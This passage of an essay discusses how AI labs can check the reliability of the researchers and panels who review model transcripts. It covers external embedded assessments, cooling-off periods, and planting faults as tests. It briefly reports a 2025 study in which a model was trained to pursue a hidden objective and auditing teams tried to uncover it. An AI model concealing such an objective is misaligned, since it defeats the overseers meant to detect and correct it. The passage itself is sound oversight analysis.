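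Outside experts depend less on the lab's goodwill. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and cooling-off periods. An assessor who hopes to work for OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient, so the cooling-off periods may matter as much as the access. The assessments are too new for anyone to know how well they work, and they cover models and safeguards, not individual researchers.

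A lab can also test its experts' judgment by planting faults for them to find. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's inner workings or its training data. Suppose a careful reader finds 80 per cent of planted faults and a careless one finds 20 per cent. If a researcher finds four out of five, a manager who first thought she was equally likely to be careful or careless should now be more than 98 per cent sure that she is careful. In the earlier example, fifty years without an accident raised the manager's confidence only to 62 per cent.

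Planted faults would make part of the transcript work measurable, and the lab could also use them to check its panels. If researchers with friends on a panel get high marks but miss the planted faults, the panel is favouring its friends. The method can't show whether someone would notice a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant. A lab that paid a large bonus for each planted fault found would also teach its staff to look for those in particular.

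Secure jobs make it easier to give a colleague a bad mark, which is an advantage of a government lab. But a secret national project might let few outsiders read its transcripts, and its panels would then consist of people who see one another every day. A private lab also has trade secrets to protect, but OpenAI has at least shown that a company can give some of its critics access.
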